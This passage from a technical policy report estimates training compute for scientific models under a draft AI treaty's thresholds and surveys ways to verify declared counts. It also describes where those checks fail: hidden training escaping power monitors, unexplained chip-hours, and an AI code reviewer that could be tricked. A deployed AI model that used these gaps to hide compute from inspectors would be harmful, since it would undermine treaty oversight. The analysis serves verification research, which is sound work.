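3. Time per update: on a single node reading only from disk, an update took 0.22 to 0.26 seconds. Efficiency fell to about 31 percent with 256 simulations, so an update there should have taken about 0.71 to 0.84 seconds.
4. Number of updates: 18,000 seconds leave room for 21,400 to 25,400.
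5. Training arithmetic: the lowest values give 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the highest 1.7 × 10¹⁹.

Changing the weights takes 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per update, less than 0.1% of the total, even if each weight needs 20 operations and all 256 copies repeat the work.

The step from single-node timings to the large run is the least certain part of the estimate. If reading from live simulations made each update twice as slow, the totals would halve. Many transformers have wider layers than MuViT, and wider layers here would raise the top figure to about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The totals could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three either way, but not by a factor of a hundred. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP each, it would take about a thousand such runs to reach 10²² FLOP.

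### The solver's arithmetic

Plasma codes like PIConGPU spend much of their time moving data between particles and the grid, so the GPUs' arithmetic units often wait for memory. They typically reach 2 to 10 percent of a chip's top speed. A comparable code on Frontier sustained about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second on each MI250X, or 3.3 percent of the 47.9 trillion that AMD lists for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

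The 1,024 simulation nodes have 4,096 GPUs. At the speed of that comparable code, they would do

4,096 × 1.6 × 10¹² × 18,000 = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The count is 7 × 10¹⁹ at 2 percent of top speed and 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 10 percent. The last count adds the training arithmetic.

| Rule | FLOP for the run | Above 10²²? |
|---|---|---|
| Job capacity, half precision | 2.9 × 10²² | Yes |
| Trainer capacity, half precision | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | No |
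| Training arithmetic | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Chosen simulation, with random inputs as in the actual run | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Chosen simulation, if the network had chosen every input | 8 × 10¹⁹ to 3.7 × 10²⁰ | No |
| All simulation | 8 × 10¹⁹ to 3.7 × 10²⁰ | No |

The highest count is between 1,700 and 5,500 times the lowest. Only the job capacity count is above the reporting level, and no count comes close to the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting each solver operation as four 16-bit operations would not change this, since the all-simulation total would still be at most about 1.5 × 10²¹.

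Trainer capacity is larger than the all-simulation total, even though it covers only 32 nodes and the total covers all 1,056. This is because trainer capacity counts what the 32 nodes could have done at half precision, and the training arithmetic comes to between 0.6 and 1.9 percent of that. Choosing between capacity and actual arithmetic therefore changes the count by more than including the simulations does, although most of the argument about training definitions concerns the simulations.

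The all-simulation total is also incomplete because it omits the earlier simulations whose saved files supplied a quarter of each batch. One simulation running for three hours on its 16 GPUs does about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the earlier jobs doubled in size from 8 simulations to 128, they ran at least 248 simulations in total, which would add about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But the same files also trained the networks in some of those earlier jobs, so the rule has the problem of shared data even within a single project.

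### When the network picks the simulations

Because the actual run used random laser settings, the chosen-simulation rule adds nothing to its training arithmetic. If the network instead directed a share q of the solver's arithmetic, the count would be

C₄ = C₃ + q × S_all

In this example, training uses 10¹⁹ FLOP and the solver uses 1.2 × 10²⁰. If the first simulations start at random and run for three hours, and the network directs only the simulations that replace them for the last two hours, q is 0.4 and the count is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the network directs every simulation, the count is 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 13 times the count when all inputs are random.

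Suppose active learning lets the Recycler reach the same accuracy with half as many simulations. The solver's arithmetic falls to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the total computation falls from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 7 × 10¹⁹. The count under the all-simulation rule falls by the same amount. Under the chosen-simulation rule, the count rises from 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10¹⁹, because it now includes the simulations, which the rule excluded when their inputs were random. A group close to a limit would have a reason to go back to random inputs, even though that would waste nearly half its computer time.

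The rule also needs a definition of choosing. A network might pick every setting, rank a list that a physicist wrote, or veto one random draw in a hundred. In the last case, the network has technically approved every simulation that ran, but nearly all of them would have run anyway. The definition matters little for this run, since even the highest count is far below 10²². For the copper network or a larger version of the Recycler, someone would have to settle it.

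### Where the 6-FLOP formula goes wrong

The formula of 6 FLOP per weight per data element worked for the Recycler because its network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, and a transformer applies each weight once to each patch. The formula is also accurate for much larger models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent. Much of the gap comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the formula is less accurate for very long inputs.

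Many scientific networks need larger corrections. Because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across a grid, its forward pass takes

2 × (weights in the layer) × G

where G is the number of points in the layer's output. A layer that looks at 3 × 3 neighbourhoods and turns 64 channels into 64 others has 36,864 weights. On a 256 × 256 grid, its forward pass takes 4.8 × 10⁹ FLOP and a training pass about three times as much. Someone who treated each field as a single data element would get a figure 65,536 times too low. The correction also has to be made layer by layer, because many of these networks shrink the grid partway through. Halving its width and height cuts a layer's arithmetic to a quarter.

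In a Fourier layer, the two sets of weights need different treatment. With c channels and K frequencies kept, a forward pass takes roughly

2Gc² + 8Kc² + 10Gc log₂G

The first term is for the local table W and the second is for the frequency tables R. The second term has a factor of 8 instead of 2 because its numbers are complex, and a complex multiplication and addition together take eight ordinary operations. The third term is for the Fourier transform and its inverse, which have no weights and so do not appear in a parameter count. On a three-dimensional grid, doubling the resolution in every direction makes the first term eight times larger and the third slightly more than eight times larger, without adding any weights.

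Frozen weights lower the count. Each takes 2 FLOP, as in the chemistry exercise, if everything before it is frozen too. If there are trainable weights earlier in the network, the gradient must still pass through the frozen layer to reach them, and each frozen weight takes 4 FLOP. The count also needs correcting for models that use only some of their weights for each input. For UMA-M, counting all the weights instead of the active ones would make the result 28 times too high.

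The largest corrections arise when the gradient passes through a solver. For a training example with n solver steps, the arithmetic is about

n × [ (1 + b + r) × S + 6 × N × d ]

Here S is the FLOP for one solver step, N the number of weights, and d the number of points or columns that the network processes per step. The 1 stands for the ordinary forward step. The factor b is the cost of the reverse step relative to the forward one. It is about 1 for linear operations, such as adding neighbouring values with fixed factors. For a product of two computed values it is closer to 2, because the gradient has to reach both of them. The factor r covers repeated work. To save memory, programs often store only some of the intermediate states and recompute the rest, which can add up to one more forward step. (If the network's forward passes are repeated as well, the 6 becomes 8.)

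These factors change how the total divides between solver and network. The earlier estimate for NeuralGCM gave the network 16 percent of the total, based on the assumption that the backward pass divides between the two in the same proportion as the forward pass. If the solver's reverse step takes only as much computation as its forward step, the network's share is 22 percent, and the upper limit for the network rises from about 2 × 10²² FLOP to 2.9 × 10²². All three legal definitions include the solver in this case, so the training-arithmetic rule should too.

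When S is hard to predict, it can be measured instead. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes doing this for a simulation of the universe on Frontier. The researchers read the GPUs' built-in counters for additions, multiplications and a few other operations for one process on each node, multiplied by eight because each node ran eight processes, and added up the nodes. This works well when all the processes run the same solver. If half of them were training a network, the sample would have to cover both kinds of process.

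### Other scientific models on the same scale

The Recycler's network is small even for a scientific model, so it is a poor guide to which others would reach the limits. The table compares it with four others, using estimates from earlier sections where they exist.

| Model | Field | Training arithmetic | Training chips at full speed | Training plus simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycler network (2026) | Plasma physics | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ to 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
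| Solver-writing language models (2026) | Numerical methods | Below 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | Almost unchanged |
| UMA-M (2025) | Molecules and materials | 1.2 × 10²¹ to 10²² | 4.6 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² to 7 × 10²³ |
| NeuralGCM, 0.7-degree grid (2024) | Weather and climate | Below 1.3 × 10²³, solver included | 1.3 × 10²³ | Higher, by an unknown amount |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Higher | Unchanged, as no solver was involved |

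The solver-writing models started from an existing language model, and their figures cover only the reinforcement learning. UMA-M's lower figure covers only its pretraining.

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates protein sequences and structures. Its developers estimate that training the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly above the threshold at which the draft treaty bans training, so repeating it would require one of the treaty's exceptions. This would be true however simulations were counted, because the network's own arithmetic exceeds the limit. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, two general-purpose language models from 2025, which puts both within a factor of five of the largest ESM3.

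How UMA-M counts against the agreement's limits depends almost entirely on the choice of rule. Its training arithmetic is at or below the reporting level, but its chips at full speed could have done almost half of what the ban allows. That arithmetic is between 0.3 and 2 percent of what the chips could have done. This suggests that low utilisation like the Recycler's is not limited to streaming, and that a capacity rule calibrated on language models will be stricter on scientific ones.

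The all-simulation rule creates an odd difficulty for NeuralGCM, which was trained on ERA5, a public weather record that many other researchers use. A weather model helped to produce ERA5, so the rule would presumably count the computing used to make it.

A model's size alone does not determine its place in the table. Walrus, the general physics model, has 1.3 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as the Recycler's network, but by the simple formula it would reach 10²² FLOP only after training on about 1.3 trillion patches. Five models are too few to represent the field, but they show that weather, chemistry and protein models are already within range of the thresholds, while a network can occupy a tenth of a leading supercomputer and stay far below them.

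### Error, records and incentives

Job capacity needs the least information, only a data sheet and the scheduler's record of nodes and hours. It is also hard to cheat, because training hidden inside a simulation still counts. The count is only two to five times too high for a job that does nothing but train a language model, but thousands of times too high for the Recycler. Like a job label that counts any training, this rule would push scientists to move small networks out of their simulation jobs, even where that made the work slower.

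Counting trainer capacity also requires knowing which processors did the training. This is easy for the Recycler because its trainer ran on its own nodes. In the cylinder run, one process did both the simulation and the training, so every processor counts as a training processor and trainer capacity equals job capacity. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could put the computing they must track on separate hardware. This would make the count clearer, but they note that it may slow communication between the parts, which would slow the runs.

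The rule also counts time that the trainer spends waiting, so the same number of samples counts more than three times as much in the Recycler's largest run as it does with eight copies of the network. Up to a point, this is a good incentive to write efficient programs, but researchers can't do much about the waiting that comes from the simulations and the network. Using the right number format and a measured utilisation would remove most of the error, and the rule would then be another way to estimate the training arithmetic.

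The training-arithmetic rule comes closest to measuring what the limits are meant to restrict. Its error for the Recycler is a factor of two or three, and it would be far smaller for a developer who knew the exact number of weights, updates and visible patches. The rule's main drawback is that it needs those details. Erben and colleagues point out that developers may regard a model's design and dataset size as trade secrets, while hardware information is usually less sensitive. University groups mostly publish such details anyway, so the objection is weaker in open science than in industry. The rule leaves researchers free to run as many simulations as they like and to arrange their jobs for speed. But it misses any ability a model gains from data that took a lot of computing to produce. This hardly matters for a surrogate of one plasma accelerator, but it could matter for a language model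 that learns from simulated rewards.

The chosen-simulation rule is meant to address that gap. It needs everything the training-arithmetic rule needs, plus a measurement of the solver's work and a record of who or what picked each set of inputs. Without a direct measurement, the Recycler's solver arithmetic is uncertain by a factor of about five. The rule also discourages active learning, which is a more serious flaw because better measurement would not fix it. One remedy would be to apply the rule only to general-purpose models, where data a model helped make is most likely to add to broad abilities. A climate or materials group could then choose its simulations by whatever method worked best.

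Under the all-simulation rule, how researchers choose their inputs makes no difference, and running fewer simulations lowers the count. But the rule requires a history of every dataset, including data from other groups and earlier years, and a way to divide shared work. The count also depends on something other than learning. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* describes a simulation that used about 9,000 Frontier nodes for just over a week and reached a peak of 5.13 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A week at that speed is 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a student later used the results to train a network as small as the one in the cylinder run, the rule would count that network at 30 times the reporting level, though its own training would account for less than a billionth of the total. Astronomers could avoid the problem by training on a cruder simulation, and the only effect would be a less accurate network.

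## Checking a declared count

Suppose a laboratory declares that a run like the Recycler's used 10¹⁹ FLOP for learning and the rest of its compute for physics. The weights, updates and batch sizes behind that figure come from the laboratory's own software. In arms control terms, the laboratory is the prover and whoever checks the declaration is the verifier. The verifier has to test whether the run happened as described, and whether the same chips also did work the laboratory left out.

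Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe such tests in detail. They mostly have in mind AI work on thousands of chips for months, but a short appendix lists five options for other work on AI chips:

- The prover runs the work on other chips, such as CPUs.
- The prover does the task with a neural network, so that the checks for AI apply.
- The verifier uses a checking procedure designed for that kind of work.
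- The verifier classifies the work as non-AI from its code, its data movement or the layout of the machine.
- The verifier inspects the work openly, if it is not sensitive.

The list assumes that a piece of work either is AI or is not, which makes coupled runs an awkward fit.

### The options on coupled runs

Moving the simulation to CPUs requires no change if it already runs there, as in the flat-plate flow on Polaris. It would greatly slow the Recycler, because the 56 usable CPU cores on a Frontier node, at 40 billion FLOP per second each, have little more than 1 percent of the top 64-bit speed of the node's four GPUs. As with OMol25, running the simulation on CPUs could also keep the verifier from seeing it. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, leaves CPUs out of its analysis. In NeuralGCM and the cylinder run, the solver and the network exchange data throughout each training example, so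 putting them on different chips would add a transfer to every exchange.

Using a network to do the physics is circular for the Recycler, because the run is supposed to produce a network that can replace the plasma simulation.

Classification works well on simpler jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe clamped around one GPU's power cable to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPU's built-in readings of power, temperature and memory use to tell training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of GPU. Accuracy fell in both studies when the operator disguised the training. Both studies included scientific calculations such as Fourier transforms, but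 neither tested a coupled run, and most of Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI samples repeat a single operation.

Even a perfect classifier would not measure the amount of computation. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each five-second recording of training contained at least one complete weight update. The cylinder run made an update about every 80 seconds, so a detector that looks for updates would flag roughly one in 16 five-second windows. That fraction depends on how often the program updates the network and has no fixed relation to the arithmetic done by the network or the solver.

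Open inspection suits university science best. PIConGPU is already open source, and a plasma group has few secrets to protect. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that reading the code takes little new technology, so access to it can make up for immature verification tools. A company or a weapons laboratory would find it much harder to grant that access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests letting an AI model read the code and report only whether it complies. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the review happens every time and that nobody can trick the model.

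### Rerunning part of the run

That leaves a procedure designed for the work. For physics simulations, Baker and colleagues suggest the method that researchers have proposed for AI training, partial re-execution:

1. During the run, the prover saves the full state of the program at intervals. It gives the verifier a hash of each state, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
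3. On a computer that both sides trust not to leak secrets, the verifier loads the state at the start of an interval and runs the declared code to the end of it.
4. The verifier compares the result with the state the prover saved there.

If a fraction f of the intervals is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 percent of the intervals are false, checking 60 at random will catch at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time. A record with only a few false intervals will usually pass, so Baker and colleagues also want low-compute tests on every interval, and constraints that make a convincing record hard to produce without doing the work. They say it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

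The method is easiest to apply when calculations are independent of each other, like the 7,646 DFT calculations in the copper search. Each takes 10 CPU-hours, so a verifier could repeat 60 of them in about 600 CPU-hours.

The Recycler is much harder to check. The table gives estimates of what a verifier would need to restart it partway through, based on the earlier estimate of 24.5 million weights.

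| Part of the run | What a restart needs | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Weights, plus the two running averages per weight that common optimizers keep | 0.3 GB |
| Buffers | The 37 samples held by each of 256 copies | 10.8 TB |
| Batch log | The simulation, time step and position of every cube used in training | A few GB for the whole run |
| Simulations | Fields, particles, laser settings and random-number state | 3.2 TB for the fields, plus the particles |

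The batch log is necessary because the trainer builds each batch from whatever samples have arrived by then. A rerun with the same random seeds would therefore use different batches if the data arrived at slightly different times.

Rao and colleagues saved 11 snapshots of each simulation, but these contain only the electric and magnetic fields and the current. PIConGPU moves individual particles, so it cannot restart from these snapshots. A verifier would have to rerun a simulation from the beginning, which takes two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

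Saving the training batches would avoid this for the network's part. Each update uses about 33 gigabytes of batches. The whole run uses 700 to 830 terabytes, far more than the project could store, but ten consecutive updates need only a third of a terabyte. The verifier would have to specify which updates to save during the run, before the buffers deleted the data. It could then repeat those updates without any simulation and confirm the training arithmetic.

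The verifier would still not know where the data came from, or what the 1,024 simulation nodes had been doing. To find out, it has to regenerate the discarded stream from the solver and compare it with the saved batches. Each update averages the gradients of all 256 copies, so regenerating the data for even one update means rerunning all 256 simulations. If each copy's gradient (about 100 megabytes) were also saved, the verifier could check a sample. It could rerun a few simulations, check the gradients of the copies they fed, and recompute the average using the saved gradients for the rest.

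### Rounding differences

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order their threads finish. Different models of GPU also round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that returns 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

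For network training alone, rounding differences are manageable over short stretches. According to *SciCheck* (2026), repeating a few updates from the same starting state with the same batches gives the same result apart from rounding. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit found by experiment, because forcing an exact match is hard in training code written for speed.

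A chaotic simulation amplifies the differences. If a small difference doubles every d steps, then after n steps it has grown from δ₀ to

δₙ = δ₀ × 2^(n/d)

With 64-bit numbers, the initial difference δ₀ is around 10⁻¹⁶ of the value and must double about 47 times to reach 1 percent. With 32-bit numbers, it must double about 17 times. If the difference doubled every 100 steps, a rerun would stay within 1 percent for about 4,700 steps in 64-bit arithmetic and 1,700 in 32-bit. A Recycler simulation has 110,000 steps. If its plasma behaved like this, a rerun from the beginning would diverge from the original early on, and the prover would need to save a complete state about every thousand steps.

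Hashes can't verify regenerated data, because even the smallest rounding difference changes the hash completely, so the prover has to keep some of the original values for comparison. Over longer stretches, a verifier could compare averages, such as the total energy or the electron spectrum, which chaos disturbs much less. But many different runs share the same averages, so a match shows that the physics is plausible but is only weak evidence that this particular run took place.

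In training through the solver, the gradient contains the product of the derivatives of all the steps, so in a chaotic flow small differences in the state can become large differences in the gradient. Short training runs, like the cylinder's 50 steps, limit this effect.

### Why random data order does not help

One of the strongest constraints on an ordinary training record is that the prover can't choose the order of the data. The prover first commits to a complete dataset. A random number that neither side controls then sets the order in which the network sees the examples, and the verifier checks that the record follows that order. Baker and colleagues explain that this defeats any false record that depends on a carefully arranged sequence of examples.

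A streaming run has no complete dataset to commit to, and its buffers can shuffle only the data they hold. Baker and colleagues say that random ordering is incompatible with training in which the model helps generate its own data, which would include active learning. They suggest checking how the prover generates the data instead, but do not give a tested method.

A verifier could still supply the random numbers that the Recycler uses to set the laser's width, strength and focus and to choose the cubes. The prover then couldn't select them to suit a prepared result. If the network determined the laser settings instead, as Rao and colleagues plan, the verifier would have to reload the saved network and check that it produces the same settings.

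Networks normally fit the examples they were just trained on unusually well, so another test is to check whether a saved network fits its latest batches this way. Replay weakens this test, because the better a replay buffer works, the smaller the effect should be.

### Splitting the training code

A prover's code could also do something other than what its name suggests. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the prover divide training code into three parts, which the verifier connects and runs itself:

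- the forward pass and loss, which take the weights and a batch and return one number
- the backward pass, which returns the gradient
- the update rule, which changes the weights using only the current and earlier gradients

In symbols,

gᵢ = ∇_W L( f_Wᵢ(Xᵢ) )

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights before update i, Xᵢ the batch, f the network, L the loss and gᵢ the gradient. The update rule u must be simple, for example fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. Since u receives only gradients, the weights can change only through them. The verifier can also replace the backward pass with one it knows to be correct and check whether the gradients match.

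For the Recycler, this would isolate the learning component, because the solver only supplies Xᵢ and is outside all three parts. The verifier could get the training-arithmetic figure directly by counting the arithmetic inside those parts.

In NeuralGCM and the cylinder run, the solver is inside f. The three-way split would still isolate the update, but the forward and backward passes would each contain a mixture of physics and network. A second split inside the forward pass would separate them:

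xₖ₊₁ = S( xₖ, N_W(xₖ) )

where xₖ is the state of the fluid at step k, N_W the network and S one step of the solver. The verifier could then count calls to S and N_W separately, which makes the solver's share measurable.

The backward pass through a solver is harder to replace, especially when researchers wrote it by hand for one code, as Jung and colleagues did. A verifier without a second version could test it one weight at a time. The verifier would run the whole forward pass with the weight raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divide the difference in loss by the difference in the weight. Each test takes two forward runs and checks only one of the cylinder network's 149,046 weights, so the verifier could check only a sample.

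The split means extra work for scientists, since the fastest version of a code often mixes these parts. Baker and colleagues would let provers submit one version arranged for inspection and another for speed, and check that their outputs are similar enough. The requirement also covers only learning by gradients, so the Bayesian regression in VASP and the nearest-neighbour model in Balin and Lusch's exercise would need their own rules.

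### Accounting for every chip-hour

Rerunning tests the work that the prover declared. To find work it left out, a verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the time the chips were active with the time that the declared work explains. As Scher and Thiergart put it, the aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. One version uses the formula

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP per hour × utilisation)

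Baker and colleagues assume a high utilisation so that a prover cannot gain spare time by being more efficient than the verifier expected. Utilisation of about 50 percent is common in AI training.

This figure fails badly for the Recycler's simulations. The solver did about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take about 350 of the 5,120 node-hours the simulations used if the GPUs ran at half of their top 64-bit speed. If the other 4,770 node-hours had gone into training at half of the GPUs' 16-bit speed, the training would have used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, above the level that the draft treaty requires governments to report. An honest plasma group could not account for the remaining hours from its FLOP count alone.

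The cause is the low utilisation of plasma codes. At the 3.3 percent used in the earlier estimate, the declared arithmetic accounts for nearly all the hours. But a verifier can't adopt 3.3 percent for solvers in general. Baker and colleagues found that utilisation of AI chips ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the code. Assuming 10 percent here would leave two-thirds of the hours unexplained, while assuming too low a figure would leave room for undeclared work. The Recycler's trainer has the same problem. At half of the 32-bit speed, its arithmetic accounts for only 5 to 15 percent of its 160 node-hours.

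A verifier could rerun randomly chosen stretches of a simulation on the same type of GPU and time them. This would be better than assuming a utilisation, and it doesn't require counting any FLOP. It works for the solver because each simulation needs only four nodes. It works less well for the trainer, because a small trusted computer would not reproduce the waiting that made updates about three times slower at full scale.

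A second version of accounting estimates the arithmetic from the power the chips draw. The energy per operation depends on the precision and on how much data the chip moves, so the same reading can correspond to different amounts of arithmetic in a solver and in a network. Baker and colleagues expect that power may give only a set of possibilities, and the prover would then have to prove which one is correct. In a run that switches between physics and learning on the same GPU, that set would change with every switch. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports earlier work in which power readings limited the possible hidden computing much more tightly once the verifier could rerun the declared work.

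Kimpson's own experiment tests a third version, which compares the electrical current a GPU draws with recordings of the declared work. The monitor learned only from recordings of an idle GPU and of inference. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The monitor's alarm indicates undeclared work, whether or not that work is training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time, and when Kimpson left one kind of inference out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. A solver that needs more iterations in a difficult flow might set off the alarm in the same way. The more serious problem is that the monitor no longer detects hidden training once its recordings include training, and the recordings of a coupled run must include it because training is part of the declared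 work. The experiment also used a single GPU and a small language model, so the method's performance on a supercomputer is unknown.

### Separate machines

Many of these difficulties would shrink if simulation and training ran on separate hardware. A verifier could then count the hours used by the training hardware directly and apply a different utilisation figure to each set of hardware.

The Recycler already uses separate nodes, which gives most of this benefit. Separate jobs would have forced the data onto a slower connection. Rao and colleagues do not say how much slower, but the amount of data clearly affects speed, since the trainer ran 1.6 times faster when it requested only the central part of the fields than when it read everything and cropped it afterwards.

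Separation could also support a limit on communication. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside. The outside links would be fast enough for the text that a language model reads and writes, but too slow for the gradients that groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. One Recycler simulation fits easily into such a group, but it can send the trainer up to about 1.2 gigabytes per second. The gradient of the Recycler's network is only about 0.1 gigabytes per update, and the network updates little more than once per second. A link fast enough for the physics data would therefore carry this network's gradients too.

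A one-way link might solve that, because training across groups needs traffic in both directions. The Recycler's trainer could no longer request part of a field, so the simulation would have to select the data before sending it. A one-way link would make training impossible in NeuralGCM or the cylinder run, because values and gradients have to travel both ways between solver and network.

A less costly arrangement would keep separate nodes on the same fast network and put a recording device between them. At 100 gigabytes per second, the device would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. These would give the verifier real stream data that the prover had not selected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of this general kind, but the verifier would still need later checks to establish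 whether the declared work was correct.

### What is ready in 2026

Most of these methods are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development, and work from 2026 has not overturned that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither on-chip meters nor cryptographic proofs of compliant training meet the standard a treaty would need. OVIG describes such proofs as resource-intensive and hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Some of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's 2026 catalogue are also not ready to use.

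Partial re-execution is closer to ready, at least for short stretches of ordinary training, but only three of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include it. It also requires a computer that rival governments both trust. A physics simulation that uses an open-source solver and published inputs is easier to check, because nothing in it is secret and a verifier could rerun it on its own machine.

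The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop less intrusive methods. On a scientific machine, inspectors could start by reading the code, comparing the declared updates with the scheduler's records, and repeating a few standalone calculations. If doubt remains, the fallback in *How to Catch a GPU* is to switch the hardware off and keep checking that it stays off. On a shared supercomputer, that would also stop the work of groups that had declared everything correctly.
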